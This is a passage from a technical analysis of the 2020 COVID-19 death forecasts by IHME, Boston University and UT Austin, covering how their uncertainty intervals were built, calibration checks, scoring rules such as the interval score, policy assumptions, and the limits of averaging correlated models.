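With an expected 50 deaths, the Poisson standard deviation is 7, and 95% of daily counts fall roughly between 37 and 64. Under a negative binomial with r = 10, the standard deviation rises to 17 and the range widens to about 22 to 89. With an expected two deaths, the extra variance hardly matters. The negative binomial also handles days without deaths, which an analyst cannot put on a log scale.

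Each day's deaths enter the model once, so an error on day 5 does not affect the data for later days. The model still assumes that days are independent given the curve, and reporting habits can violate this. If a state reports some of Sunday's deaths on Tuesday, a low count tends to precede a high one. The negative binomial treats both counts as independent random scatter, so its intervals are reasonable for single days but may be too wide for weekly totals.

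### IHME's intervals from past errors

On 5 April, IHME began basing its intervals on the size of its past forecasting errors instead of on the fitted curve. For each location, it fitted the model to the first n days of deaths and compared the forecasts with the deaths that followed. It repeated this for every n and recorded the errors by how many days ahead each forecast was.

A single location provides few errors for any given record length and number of days ahead, so IHME pooled errors from all locations, including those from records up to five days longer or shorter and from forecasts up to five days nearer or further ahead. It then calculated the standard deviation of the errors in the logarithm of daily deaths and drew random errors with that standard deviation around the forecast curve. *Appendix B* gives the standard deviations, and the table shows what they imply for a forecast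 of 50 deaths a day.

| Days of data | Days ahead | Standard deviation (log scale) | 95% range for a forecast of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.69 | 13 to 193 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.96 | 8 to 328 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.40 | 23 to 110 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.61 | 15 to 165 |

Basing the uncertainty on past errors was an improvement because those errors reflect the effects of daily scatter, badly estimated parameters and places where deaths did not follow a bell curve, and IHME did not need a formula for any of them. IHME measured errors in daily deaths partly because it expected them to be less correlated than errors in cumulative deaths, so it was aware of the problem that Woody and colleagues described.

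But the method used only the spread of the past errors and ignored their average. If the forecasts had been too low by a third on average, the new intervals would still have been centred on the low forecasts. With a standard deviation of 0.40 in the log errors, the 95% intervals would then have covered about 83% of outcomes.

Long-range forecasts were a bigger problem. A place with 20 days of data had past errors only for forecasts at most 14 days ahead, and IHME used the last available standard deviation for every later day. The interval for daily deaths therefore stopped widening, in percentage terms, after two weeks. But curves that fit the data equally well keep moving apart for much longer, and they differ most in their final death tolls.

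Manchester Ink Link's copy of the release notes shows how the US intervals changed.

| | 2 April release | 5 April release |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the peak day | 2,644 (1,216 to 4,136) | 3,130 (1,282 to 7,703) |
| Total deaths | 93,531 (39,966 to 177,866) | 81,766 (49,431 to 136,401) |

The interval for the peak day widened, but the interval for total deaths narrowed. IHME changed several other parts of the model on the same day, so the new method may not have caused either change. On 20 May, IHME raised its forecast to 143,357 deaths, which was within the 2 April interval but above the 5 April one. Neither interval allowed for the easing of restrictions, which caused much of that increase.

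In Think Global Health, IHME staff point out that their 26 May estimate was still within the range they had published on 30 March. This is a weak test of the forecast, given that the range in the first release, on 26 March, ran from 38,242 to 162,106 deaths.

### How often the next day's deaths fell inside

Roman Marchant, Sally Cripps and other statisticians compared each state's recorded deaths with the 95% interval IHME had published for that day. In IHME's early forecasts, the next day's deaths fell outside the interval up to 70% of the time, according to Cripps. If the intervals had been accurate and the states' errors independent, chance would rarely have put more than 12% of states outside.

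In *Hey! Let's check the calibration of some coronavirus forecasts* (2020), on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Cripps worried that a model with so much trouble predicting the next day would do worse over longer periods. The next-day result is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because IHME's first intervals were for the average curve, not the daily counts. For example, if a state's true average is 50 deaths a day and IHME estimates it with a standard error of 3, the interval is 44 to 56. If the counts scatter as in the negative binomial example with r equal to 10, only about a quarter of them fall inside, even though the curve is very accurate.

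One reader of the blog noticed that the model had predicted too few deaths in some states on 31 March and too many in the same states on 1 April. Noisy counts would produce that pattern, since a smooth curve cannot follow them. Noise would also explain the group's finding that the forecasts did not become more accurate as the forecast day came closer. Daily noise largely cancels over several weeks, so these misses would have mattered less to a hospital planning its capacity for the month than the coverage figures suggest. But IHME published the intervals as ranges for daily deaths, and they were far too narrow for that.

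IHME's assumed errors made this worse. For its short-term fit, IHME assumed an error of 0.25%, or 2.5 deaths in a total of 1,000, while chance variation would be at least 32 deaths.

After IHME changed its method, coverage rose to between 82% and 100% on most days in April. It fell again after IHME replaced its curve-fitting model in early May.

The intervals had become much wider by April, so the April figures are less of a success than they look. For a state with ten days of data, an interval of 13 to 193 deaths around a forecast of 50 will contain the next day's count nearly every time, even if the forecast is off by a factor of two. That interval is also little help to a hospital, which would need to prepare quite differently for 13 deaths than for 193.

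Another reader of Gelman's blog gave the extreme example of a forecaster who achieves 96% coverage by predicting between zero and infinitely many deaths in 48 states and something absurd in the other two. Averaging over states can also hide where the misses occur. Readers argued about whether IHME's model did well only in states with few deaths, where almost any forecast is close. One pointed out that the forecast for New York, which had the most deaths per head, was close every day, while the forecast for New Jersey, which had the second most, missed every day. A forecast that misses every day is probably wrong in a consistent way, and wider intervals in other states would not fix it.

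Coverage can expose intervals that are too narrow, as it did in IHME's first forecasts, but high coverage means little without knowing how wide the intervals are. Next-day coverage is also almost no help in judging the interval for the final death toll, because the next-day interval depends mostly on daily noise, while the final-toll interval depends mostly on the width of the bell curve.

### Reading two intervals side by side

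The BU and IHME forecasts were fitted to the same reported deaths, so an error in those reports, such as an undercount in Massachusetts in early April, would affect both. The difference between the forecasts therefore comes mostly from their assumptions, and overlapping intervals do not show that those assumptions agree.

Overlapping intervals can also hide a meaningful change between successive releases of one model. According to IHME's release notes, forecasts from two releases are not substantively different if their intervals overlap a lot. Suppose two forecasts have equal standard errors, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9 because most of the data are the same. If their central figures are one standard error apart, the 95% intervals overlap for about three-quarters of their length. But the difference is 2.2 times its own standard error, which is more than a few days of new data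 would usually produce. Under IHME's rule, these forecasts would not count as substantively different, although something in the model has probably changed.

A forecaster comparing intervals from related models can use the following checks:

- Find out whether each interval is for the average curve, for daily counts or for a total. If two intervals describe different things, comparing their widths is meaningless.
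- Check the date, the policy condition and any corrections. In IHME's *Correction in Uncertainty Intervals for Cumulative COVID-19 Death Forecasts in Europe* (2020), the institute withdrew ranges it had published a day earlier because of an upload error.
- If a team fitted cumulative counts and assumed independent errors, treat the interval as too narrow, however well the curve fits.
- When the intervals overlap, check whether each central forecast lies inside the other interval, as only BU's does for Massachusetts. Don't treat the shared range there, 1,680 to 5,366, as a consensus. Neither team gave it a 95% chance, and its upper end comes from the interval that omits more sources of error.
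- When the intervals do not overlap, at least one of them leaves out something important. Look first for a difference in the policy condition, then in the priors. The wider interval is not automatically the better one.
- Compare each interval with the same model's later forecasts. New data reveal only part of what was unknown, so a revised central figure should seldom fall outside the earlier interval. One of the blog's readers compared IHME's forecasts of 5, 9 and 12 April for the ten European countries with the worst outlook. In two of them, the intervals for deaths by the end of May did not even overlap from one week to the next.
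- Ask for past coverage at the forecast distance that matters for the decision, along with the average width of the intervals.

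## Scoring the forecasts against later deaths

In April 2020, Marsland and Mehta wrote that it would be interesting to see which of the two fitting procedures predicted better where they disagreed. Later death counts can partly show which did. An analyst should choose the forecasts, the deaths and the measure of error before looking at the results, because forecasts that IHME released only four days apart score very differently.

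### Setting the rules first

1. Freeze one version of each forecast. IHME (2020) told Dutch health officials in mid-April that it planned to update its projections three times a week. The versions compared here are IHME's release of 13 April and BU's fit to data up to 15 April. When a news report gives a state's total without a release date, the national total beside it often identifies the release. For example, Greenspun (2020) quotes 8,219 deaths for Massachusetts next to 68,841 for the country, which was IHME's figure on 13 April.
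2. Fix the target and the date. IHME fitted confirmed deaths and forecast up to 4 August 2020, so the target is the number of confirmed deaths reported by that day. BU's total has no end date, but its curve for Massachusetts is flat well before August.
3. Choose the regions by a rule, such as every region where the central forecasts differ by more than a factor of 1.5.
4. For each region and each model, check whether the assumed policy stayed in place, and record the date when it stopped.
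5. Choose the score, and check that the intervals claim the same level of confidence.
6. Compute the scores for both models and for a simple baseline.

The third step finds the regions that best separate the models. At least one model must be badly wrong in each of these regions, so the models' average error there exaggerates their error in general. A random sample of the other regions would show whether the models were right or wrong when they agreed.

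### Choosing a score

Let y be the recorded death toll and m the central forecast. The absolute error is |y − m|, measured in deaths. The log error is |ln(y/m)|, and raising e to that number gives the factor by which the forecast was too high or too low.

Absolute error suits hospitals, which need to know how many beds to provide. But averaging it over regions lets the largest outbreaks mostly determine the result. It also limits the penalty for forecasting too few deaths, since the error can't exceed the actual toll.

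Relative error, which divides the miss by the recorded count, solves the first problem but not the second. Bhatia, Parag and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends*, used it to score their own weekly death forecasts for 81 countries. If 1,000 people die, forecasts of 250 and 4,000 are both wrong by a factor of four, but their relative errors are 0.75 and 3. The log error is 1.39 for both.

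Log error also suits epidemic forecasts because an error in the growth rate has the same effect on the score in a small town as in New York. If a forecaster overestimates the daily growth rate by 0.02, the log of daily deaths is 0.28 too high after two weeks in either place. One drawback is that forecasting 8 deaths when 4 occur counts as much as forecasting 8,000 when 4,000 occur. Another is that zero has no logarithm, so analysts usually add 1 to every count. Analysts can report both scores instead of choosing between them.

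For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

S = (u − l) + (2/α)·max(0, l − y) + (2/α)·max(0, y − u)

Lower scores are better. The first term is the width of the interval, and the other two penalise an observed death count that falls below or above it. For a 95% interval α is 0.05, so each death by which the count falls outside the interval adds 40 points.

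The factor of 40 gives forecasters a reason to report the 95% interval they actually believe. Raising the upper limit by one death always adds one point to the score, and subtracts 40 if the toll turns out higher. This improves the expected score only if the chance of a higher toll is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is the chance that a 95% interval should leave above its upper limit. The same formula works on the log scale if the analyst replaces y, l and u with their logarithms.

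A score needs a baseline, because a model can outperform another model and still forecast poorly. Bhatia and colleagues used two simple baselines, the average of the last ten daily counts and a straight line through them. They divided the model's error by the baseline's, so a ratio above 1 means that the model did worse than the baseline. For a final toll, a comparable baseline is twice the deaths so far, which assumes that the epidemic peaks today.

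### Massachusetts

On 4 August 2020 Massachusetts reported 8,436 confirmed deaths, according to WHDH. IHME's central forecast was 8,219 and BU's was 1,993. IHME's forecast has the smaller absolute error for any count above 5,106 and the smaller log error for any count above 4,047, so it scores better on both measures.

Both intervals have a nominal coverage of 95%. The table also includes scores for IHME's 17 April release, whose totals appear in *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*.

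| | IHME, 13 April | IHME, 17 April | BU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 8,219 | 3,236 | 1,993 |
| 95% interval | 1,680 to 25,347 | 1,289 to 9,426 | 1,302 to 5,366 |
| Absolute error | 217 | 5,200 | 6,443 |
| Log error | 0.03 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| Interval score | 23,667 | 8,137 | 126,864 |
| Interval score, log scale | 2.7 | 2.0 | 19.5 |

The upper end of BU's interval was 3,070 deaths below the count, and that miss accounts for almost all of its interval score. The score also penalises width, and BU's interval was so much narrower than IHME's that it would have scored better for any toll up to about 5,860. Doubling the deaths so far gives a baseline forecast of 2,216, with a log error of 1.34, and BU's fitted curve did slightly worse.

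Which of the two IHME releases ranks higher depends on the score. The earlier central forecast was closer, missing by 217 deaths while the later one missed by 5,200. But the later release has the better interval score because its range was a third as wide and still contained the death count. An analyst who chose the score after seeing the results could make either release look better.

IHME's near-perfect result also depends partly on which release is scored. Of six totals that IHME gave for Massachusetts between late March and 17 April, two were within 3% of the count and the other four were 20% to 79% too low. The average log error over all six is 0.53, a factor of 1.7. This is a fairer measure of IHME's forecasting for the state in those weeks, and it is still smaller than BU's factor of 4.2.

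Scores also depend on whether a forecast's central figure is a mean or a median. IHME reports a mean, which lies above the median (the value the toll is equally likely to exceed or fall short of) when the distribution has a long upper tail. If IHME's distribution was roughly normal on the log scale, its interval implies a median of about 6,500 and a mean of about 8,300, close to the published 8,219. Forecasters minimize both expected absolute error and expected log error by reporting the median. Scored on 6,500, IHME would have missed by about 1,900 deaths, still less than a third of BU's miss.

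### Whether the policies lasted

The August death toll can test a forecast only if the policy the forecast assumed was still in force when the people who died were infected. The table shows how long the assumed policies stayed in force in four of the disputed regions.

| Region | BU's condition: current policies continue | IHME's condition: missing closures follow, and all stay |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Held until reopening, planned from 18 May | Failed, because the governor never ordered people to stay at home |
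| Florida | Held until early May, when the state lifted its stay-at-home order in most counties | Held until the same date |
| Georgia | Held until late April, when restaurants and theatres reopened | Held until the same date |
| Sweden | Held at least through May | Failed, because the government never ordered the closures |

For countries, the Oxford index gives a more detailed record because it rates the strictness of each government's measures from 0 to 100 every day. BU's condition holds while the score stays near its mid-April value. IHME's condition for Sweden could be met only if the score rose.

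Analysts can still test a forecast for a while after a policy change breaks one of its conditions, because deaths lag behind infections. Under the delay weights in UT's model, 94% of the people who die two weeks after the change caught the virus before it. They can therefore score each forecast fairly up to about two weeks after its condition fails, if the teams published daily curves as well as totals.

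This rule matters most in Massachusetts. By 12 May, before any reopening, the state had recorded 5,141 deaths, more than two and a half times the total BU had forecast for the whole epidemic. BU's condition still held, so a change of policy cannot explain the error.

IHME's forecast is harder to judge because it assumed a stay-at-home order in Massachusetts that never came. An order should have reduced deaths, so an accurate forecast for that scenario would have been below the actual count. IHME's figure was only 3% below the count, which suggests that the forecast was somewhat too high for the conditions it assumed.

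On 4 May, IHME (2020) expected 31 states to have eased their distancing measures by 11 May. An August death toll for those states reflects both errors in the April models and the effects of reopening, and no score can separate the two.

### Sweden, Florida, Georgia and the Netherlands

Marsland and Mehta give BU's total for Massachusetts as a number, but the totals for the other regions appear only in a figure and in data files released with their code. A full comparison requires those files. IHME's releases can still be scored against later counts, and the scores show how much accuracy depends on the date of the forecast.

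Sweden had recorded 5,646 deaths by 21 July, according to Medical Xpress' *Another 3,000 COVID-19 deaths likely in Sweden* (2020). The target date was two weeks later, so the August count would have been slightly higher. The table compares the July count with IHME's successive forecast totals. The IHME figures for 10 and 13 April come from Boone County Watchdog, and those for May come from Greenspun.

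| IHME release | Forecast deaths in Sweden | Forecast divided by count |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | 4,182 | 0.7 |
| 10 April | 13,259 | 2.3 |
| 13 April | 18,322 | 3.2 |
| 17 April | 5,890 | 1.04 |
| Early May | Roughly 15,000 | 2.7 |
| 20 May | 5,129 | 0.9 |

Marsland and Mehta compared their forecast with the worst of the six IHME releases. Any BU forecast between 1,740 and 18,322 total deaths would have had a smaller log error than that release. Sweden already had 1,333 deaths when IHME published its next release, so BU only had to forecast a modest rise from there to have the smaller error.

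Scoring the 17 April release instead would have given IHME an error of 4%. The early May release, however, forecast a peak of 494 deaths a day on 23 May. Around that date, Greenspun reports, the actual daily figures were 40 and 54. The good forecast is therefore little evidence of how good IHME's method was, since the method was badly wrong about the same country before and after it.

Schroeder defends IHME by arguing that nobody can refute a conditional projection whose condition failed. By the same reasoning, IHME's projection of 5,890 deaths for Sweden cannot count as a success, because Sweden never imposed the closures that IHME assumed.

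Florida's forecast fell from about 4,750 deaths to 1,363 between the releases of 13 and 17 April. WUSF attributed the drop in part to the stay-at-home order working better than expected. Florida Politics' *Peak of daily COVID-19 deaths still in Florida’s future, model now shows* reported 1,721 deaths in the state soon after the order ended. Nearly all of those people had caught the virus before the reopening, so the central forecast of 17 April was too low even under its assumption that restrictions would continue. Its interval, 775 to 3,430, still contained the count.

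The order also lost some of its effect before the state lifted it. The same article reports that people's movements fell to 44% of normal when the order began and had climbed back to 57% by the time it ended. IHME's condition still held in law, but people's behaviour had moved away from it. UT defined its condition by movement, so that condition would have failed earlier and more visibly.

Florida Politics reported 2,319 deaths by late May. The two April forecasts have equal log error at a toll of about 2,540 and equal absolute error at about 3,060. Florida's toll passed both numbers during the summer, so scoring on 4 August favours the older forecast, which predicted more deaths. But by then the toll included many people infected after the reopening, and neither April forecast was meant to cover those deaths.

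Georgia's record is similar, but there is less data. IHME's 5 April release forecast just over 3,400 deaths (News4Jax, 2020), and its 17 April release cut this to 1,369, with an interval of 670 to 3,828. The state reopened restaurants and theatres at about the time its toll reached 995, according to SouthGATV's *Georgia’s daily coronavirus deaths will nearly double by August*. Miller's *Georgia Tech model predicts jump in COVID cases, deaths in state* reports that the toll was already 1,360 when Georgia Tech released a new model. That was nine fewer than IHME's 17 April forecast for the whole first wave, and people were still dying.

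*Covid-19 deaths in NL projected to hit 5,800* (NL Times, 2020) reports that IHME first forecast 5,808 deaths in the Netherlands, with the last around 11 May. IHME's 17 April release forecast 6,814, with an interval of 4,035 to 14,051. The two forecasts differ by 17%, far less than the Swedish ones, so the choice of release matters less here. Scoring the Dutch disagreement requires BU's data file, IHME's 13 April file and the August count from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute.

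The 17 April revision lowered the forecasts for Massachusetts, Florida and Georgia, where later death counts matched or exceeded the original forecasts. In Sweden, it removed a very large overestimate. Because IHME changed several parts of its model at once, we cannot tell from the scores which change helped in Sweden or hurt in the American states.

### UT's 13-day test

In a cleaner test over a shorter period, UT fitted its model to deaths up to 3 April, forecast the next 13 days for every state, and compared its forecasts with those IHME had made public on 3 April. UT's average absolute error was 13.2 deaths per state per day, 42% lower than IHME's 22.8. UT's 95% intervals contained 98.4% of the recorded daily counts.

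The main strength of this test is that policy hardly affects deaths over 13 days. Nearly everyone who died by 16 April had caught the virus before the forecasts were made, so neither team can blame its errors on a forecast condition that wasn't met. The test also covers all the states instead of a few disputed ones.

But UT designed, ran and reported the test itself. The team included a seven-day average of people's movements in its model because this improved the forecasts. If UT judged that improvement on the same 13 days, the published error is lower than it would have been on new days.

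The average also doesn't show which states the gain came from. A difference of 9.6 deaths per state per day adds up to about 480 deaths a day across 50 states. New York alone was recording several hundred deaths a day, so a large error there could account for much of the gap even if the two models performed alike elsewhere. Average log errors, or a count of the states in which each model was closer, would have shown whether it did.

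The UT team called its coverage slightly conservative. Intervals with true 95% coverage should miss about 32 of the 650 counts (13 days in 50 states). UT's missed about 10, so they were wider than necessary. This is a much smaller fault than the one Marchant's group found in IHME's early intervals, but without the average width of UT's intervals, nobody can tell how much precision they lost.

IHME also revised its method on 5 April, so the test compares UT with a version that was public for about two days, and doesn't evaluate the forecasts that Marsland and Mehta examined. For the national peak on 15 April, IHME announced 2,481 deaths, while *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* gives almost 3,500. That is about 50 to 70 per state, so an average error of 13.2 is roughly a fifth to a quarter of the average state's daily deaths at the peak. The test also lacks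 a baseline such as a ten-day average, which might have done nearly as well in states with few deaths.

### Counts that change

Massachusetts changed its definition of a COVID-19 death between the forecast and the target date. In April it reported only deaths of people who had tested positive. From 1 June it added probable deaths, and in July it separated confirmed and probable deaths again, according to NBC Boston's *Another 17 Coronavirus Deaths, 165 More Cases Confirmed in Mass*. On 3 August the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *COVID-19 Dashboard* (2020) listed 8,427 confirmed deaths, and 8,648 including probable ones.

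Adding the probable deaths doubles IHME's error, from 217 to about 440, but barely changes BU's. The count would have to fall by about 40% to reverse the ranking on absolute error, and no plausible revision would lower it that much. For any two forecasts, an analyst can find the death count at which they have equal error and check whether a revision could cross it. If it could, the analyst should report the score for each definition of the death count.

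Revisions matter more for daily deaths, because states often report a death days or weeks after it happened. According to WHDH, Massachusetts reported no new deaths on 30 June. The dashboard, which sorts deaths by the day they occurred, shows 15 for that date. A forecast of 15 deaths would have no error when scored against the dashboard, but would be 15 too high when scored against the number reported that day.

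The analyst should score each forecast against the death series its model was fitted to. IHME used deaths by day of death where it could, and Marsland and Mehta used the Johns Hopkins University totals, which followed the official reports. When a government adds a block of old deaths on one day, both forecasts appear to fail on that day. Bhatia and colleagues corrected such anomalies with a second source of data, then took a three-day average of the counts before scoring. They did not score weekly totals, because these can make errors look smaller than they are.

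### Too few independent regions

The five disputed regions are too few to rank the models in general. Even if the regions were independent and the models equally good, one model or the other would score better in all five by chance 1 time in 16.

Regions are not independent either. Massachusetts, Connecticut and Rhode Island had neighbouring outbreaks, and an error in IHME's closure prior would push all three forecasts in the same direction. If the errors in n regions have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the regions provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five regions with a correlation of 0.5 therefore provide about as much as 1.7 independent regions. Adding later forecasts for the same regions helps even less, because they use mostly the same data.

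A second wave also distorts the comparison. IHME restricted its April projections to the first wave, and BU's curve has only one peak. In a state with a summer wave, the toll on 4 August therefore includes deaths that neither forecast covers, which favours the higher forecast. An analyst can end the comparison when daily deaths reach their lowest point between the waves, but should set that rule in advance because the date is a matter of judgement.

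### A right total for the wrong reasons

IHME's forecast for Massachusetts could have come close to the toll by luck, and one way to check is to score the course of the epidemic as well as its end. A single bell curve with IHME's total, its 5 May peak and a width of 18 days, which matched the deaths up to 15 April, gives about 5,350 deaths by 12 May. The state had recorded 5,141 by then. The long epidemic that IHME predicted was therefore also close to the recorded deaths at a date when the total was still unknown.

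The same bell curve predicts only about 70 deaths after 17 June, but the dashboard shows about 780 between 18 June and 1 August. The final total was nearly right because the curve overestimated deaths through mid-June by almost 300, which offset part of the later shortfall. IHME's published curve was not a single bell, so the numbers for the actual forecast would differ somewhat, but any symmetric curve with that peak would have trouble matching such a long tail.

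IHME's explanation for the high toll is also untested. Its model predicted more deaths in Massachusetts because the state had not ordered people to stay at home. The Associated Press (2020) reported that 5,602 of the state's 8,769 confirmed and probable deaths by 12 August, nearly 64%, were at long-term care homes. Outbreaks there depend on staffing, testing and protective equipment, and a stay-at-home order affects them only indirectly. The model may therefore have raised its forecast by about the right amount for a reason that had little to do with most of the deaths.

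The care-home figure does not prove this explanation, because staff catch the virus in the community and bring it to work, so an order might have prevented some of these outbreaks. Testing the explanation would require comparing many states with and without orders, including how many of their deaths occurred in care homes.

### What a score says about one prior

A score depends on the whole forecast, including the data, the curve, the blending of fits and the method for computing intervals. IHME's better score in Massachusetts therefore does not show that its closure prior was better than BU's flat priors.

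If each forecast is treated as a normal distribution on the log scale, centred on the middle of its interval, IHME's forecast made the recorded toll about 85 times as likely as BU's did. But Marsland and Mehta had called their intervals lower bounds on the uncertainty. If BU's interval had been twice as wide on the log scale, about as wide as IHME's, the ratio would have been about 3.5. Most of the evidence against BU's forecast therefore counts against the width of its interval, and much less of it counts against leaving out information from other places.

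To score a prior, an analyst has to change only that prior. For IHME's closure prior, that means scoring the April program's forecasts for every region twice, once as published and once with the prior made nearly flat. The average difference in score measures what the prior contributed to that model. It may not carry over to another model, since a prior that improves the forecasts of a bell curve with badly estimated errors could be useless in UT's model, which handles the errors differently.

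A prior that describes how regions vary can also be checked without any forecast. IHME's prior on αβ implies that the peak comes about 2.85 widths after the threshold day, and its prior on γ gives the expected peak for each closure score. Once the first wave is over, the analyst can fit every region's complete record with flat priors and compare the estimates with IHME's priors. If far more than 5% of the regions fall outside a prior's 95% range, that prior was too narrow, and if most fall on one side of its centre, it was biased. The check works only where a single bell fits the complete wave, so it would exclude places such as New York.

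## Errors the forecasts share, and how to combine them

Comparing forecasts with each other cannot reveal an error they all contain, and the IHME, BU and UT forecasts have a lot in common. BU took the erf curve from IHME, UT built its model in response to IHME's, and all three teams fitted reported deaths. All three also assumed a single wave, so none could forecast a second.

BU's and IHME's totals agreed for most countries and states. This agreement is decent evidence that the teams' different priors mattered little in those places, but very weak evidence that deaths would follow a bell curve, because both teams assumed one before looking at the data.

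### What averaging can remove

Suppose that n forecasts have errors that average zero, with the same variance v and a correlation of ρ between any two. The error of their average has the variance

Var(average) = v · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The table shows how much of one model's error variance remains.

| Correlation between errors | Average of 3 models | Average of 10 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% |
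| 0.5 | 67% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 82% |

Nobody has measured the correlation between the three April models' errors, but 0.8 is plausible for models that share a curve and a data source. At that correlation, three models give about as much information as 1.15 independent ones, and averaging them cuts the typical error by only 7%.

The formula works this way because each error has two parts. At a correlation of 0.8, four-fifths of the variance comes from error that all the models share, which averaging doesn't reduce. The remaining fifth is specific to each model, and only that part makes the forecasts disagree. If each model typically misses by 1,000 deaths, the three forecasts will scatter around their average by only about 450, while the average typically misses by 930. A forecaster who treated the three forecasts as independent would calculate a standard error of about 260 from that scatter.

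### Where the bell failed

The flat and lopsided peaks that IHME soon found were one failure of the bell. Slow declines, like the one in Massachusetts, were another.

A plateau at the peak or a slow decline after it adds many deaths to the total. A bell with a width of 10 days has a final toll of about 25 times the deaths on the peak day. If deaths stay at the peak for ten days before they fall, the toll is 40% higher. If there is no plateau but deaths halve only every three weeks after the peak, it is 71% higher. With both, it more than doubles. Each departure makes every bell forecast too low, whichever priors the team chose, so averaging several of these forecasts would not help.

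The forecasts did worse on later waves. The United States had a summer wave in the South and Southwest in 2020, a much bigger one the following winter, and another in 2021 when the Delta variant spread. A single bell curve fitted in April 2020 predicts almost no deaths in any of them.

### The argument over curve fitting

Jewell and colleagues had warned of this on 14 April 2020. They objected that IHME's projections came from a statistical model with "no epidemiologic basis" and compared it to Farr's law, an old method in which a forecaster assumes that an epidemic follows a normal curve and shifts and scales that curve to fit the data. They pointed out that many such curves fit the early data, and that epidemics tend to depart from the curve as they go on, for example when a second wave follows the easing of restrictions.

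They also had evidence that the forecasts were unstable. IHME's forecast of total deaths in New York rose from 10,243 on 27 March to 15,546 on 30 March. The model also implied that the virus would infect less than 5% of the population. If it infected more, they wrote, deaths would exceed IHME's upper limits, which newspapers and social media were treating as the worst case.

Most of this applies equally to BU's curve and to UT's, since neither describes how people infect one another.

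The curve-fitters had a reasonable reply. *Appendix B* argues that a formula with a few parameters can pick out the trend in noisy counts, that each parameter is interpretable and can be predicted from covariates, and that rigid assumptions make the forecasts more stable. The University of Texas's *Mortality Modeling FAQ* adds that fitting a curve doesn't require estimating transmission or recovery rates, some of which were still hard to estimate.

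This case is strong over two or three weeks, because most of the deaths come from past infections and the lack of a theory of transmission matters little. Over several months, the curve's rigid shape largely determines the forecast. The appeal to stability is also less convincing than it sounds, given how much the New York forecast changed in three days.

IHME and its critics disagreed less than their language suggests. Jewell and colleagues accepted that IHME's model might be reliable for short-term projections. Aleksandr Aravkin, who described the method for IHME in May 2020, wrote that its original purpose was to estimate when peaks would come. The main problem was that IHME also published totals for August.

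Transmission models usually err in the opposite direction, which makes the two kinds of model useful together. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* notes that transmission models tend to overestimate deaths, because infections in such a model can keep doubling. In reality, people grow cautious and governments impose restrictions as deaths rise, but few models of the time included that reaction.

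### How IHME and UT repaired their models

IHME made its first repair on 17 April, when it adopted a weighted sum of 13 copies of the bell curve. The copies peak at different times, from 12 days before the fitted peak to 12 days after it. The program chooses the weights, each between 0 and 1, that bring the sum closest to the recorded deaths. The weights need not add up to 1, so the fit can change the total deaths as well as the shape of the curve.

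Equal weights increase the width of a 10-day bell to about 12.5 days, and unequal weights can produce a flat top or a lopsided curve. But the last copy peaks only 12 days after the original. Even if that copy received all the weight, daily deaths six weeks after the original peak would be about 1% of their maximum. The sum of bells could therefore follow New York's long peak, but not a decline lasting months or a second wave.

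The hybrid that IHME introduced on 4 May kept the erf curve only as the first stage of a transmission model. On 29 May, about nine weeks after publishing its first forecast, IHME dropped the curve entirely and replaced it with a flexible line that relates cumulative deaths to cumulative cases.

UT kept its curve and added a transmission model beside it to handle later waves. In the second model, the rate at which people become infected depends on how much they move around, again measured by mobile phones. The *Mortality Modeling FAQ* describes how UT combined the two models separately for each state:

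1. Fit both models to the state's deaths, leaving out the last seven days.
2. Predict those seven days with each model and measure the errors.
3. Refit both models to all the data and forecast the next three weeks.
4. Average the two forecasts, giving more weight to the model that predicted the missing week better.

The method lets the weights differ between a state that is still in its first wave and one that is entering a second. Its weakness is that one week of deaths is a noisy test of a model. If a state's true average is 50 deaths a day, with the standard deviation of 17 from the earlier negative binomial example, the seven-day average has a standard error of about 6.5. Under squared error, a model that predicts 60 a day will then beat a model that correctly predicts 50 in more than a fifth of weeks.

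A week is also too short to test the transmission model for its intended use, because its forecasts can be similar to the curve's for the next seven days and very different for the third week, when a change in infections starts to appear in deaths. The two models still share some errors because they use the same death counts and phone data.

### How the repaired models performed

*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, an evaluation by IHME staff, compared seven sets of forecasts, including IHME's own. They published their data and code, so others can check the results. For forecasts released in October 2020, the median error in total deaths was 1.0% one week ahead and 26.9% twelve weeks ahead. The median error in the date of the peak grew from 8 days at one week ahead to 29 days at eight weeks ahead, and forecasts tended to place the peak about a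 week too early.

The team had posted preliminary results in July 2020 that scored IHME's curve-fitting model and its May hybrid separately. Among forecasts released in April, the curve-fitting model was the best at predicting the date of the peak six weeks ahead, missing by a median of 23 days, against 28 to 36 days for the others. Two weeks ahead, it missed by 10 days, one day more than the best model. On total deaths, it was not among the three best April models, which missed by 26.5% to 29.3% six weeks ahead. The hybrid had the lowest error among forecasts released in May, at 11.6%, against 13.1% and 14.0% for the next two.

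We would expect that pattern, because the bell curve fits flat peaks and slow declines badly, which distorts the forecast total more than the peak date. Still, a peak date that is off by 23 days is not much help to a hospital.

Total deaths became easier to forecast every month because more of each total had already happened, so the hybrid's much smaller error does not measure what its transmission stage contributed. The median error in total deaths four weeks ahead was 94.9% for forecasts released in March, when IHME's curve was the only model available, and it fell to 25.1% in April and 13.6% in May across all the models. The error in weekly deaths hardly changed, at 65.1% in April, 62.5% in May and 67.0% in June. It is fairer to compare the hybrid with the other May models, and its lead over them is small.

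In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) tested a much larger combination, the weekly ensemble of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The Hub, which a University of Massachusetts laboratory ran with CDC, averaged forecasts from dozens of teams. Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models, including the ensemble and a simple baseline, on weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, from late April 2020 to October 2021.

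The evaluation used a weighted interval score, which combines a forecast's scores at several confidence levels. It then adjusted each model's score for the difficulty of its forecasts and divided the result by the baseline's score.

| Model | Score relative to baseline (lower is better) | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes, the best single model | 0.63 | 93% |
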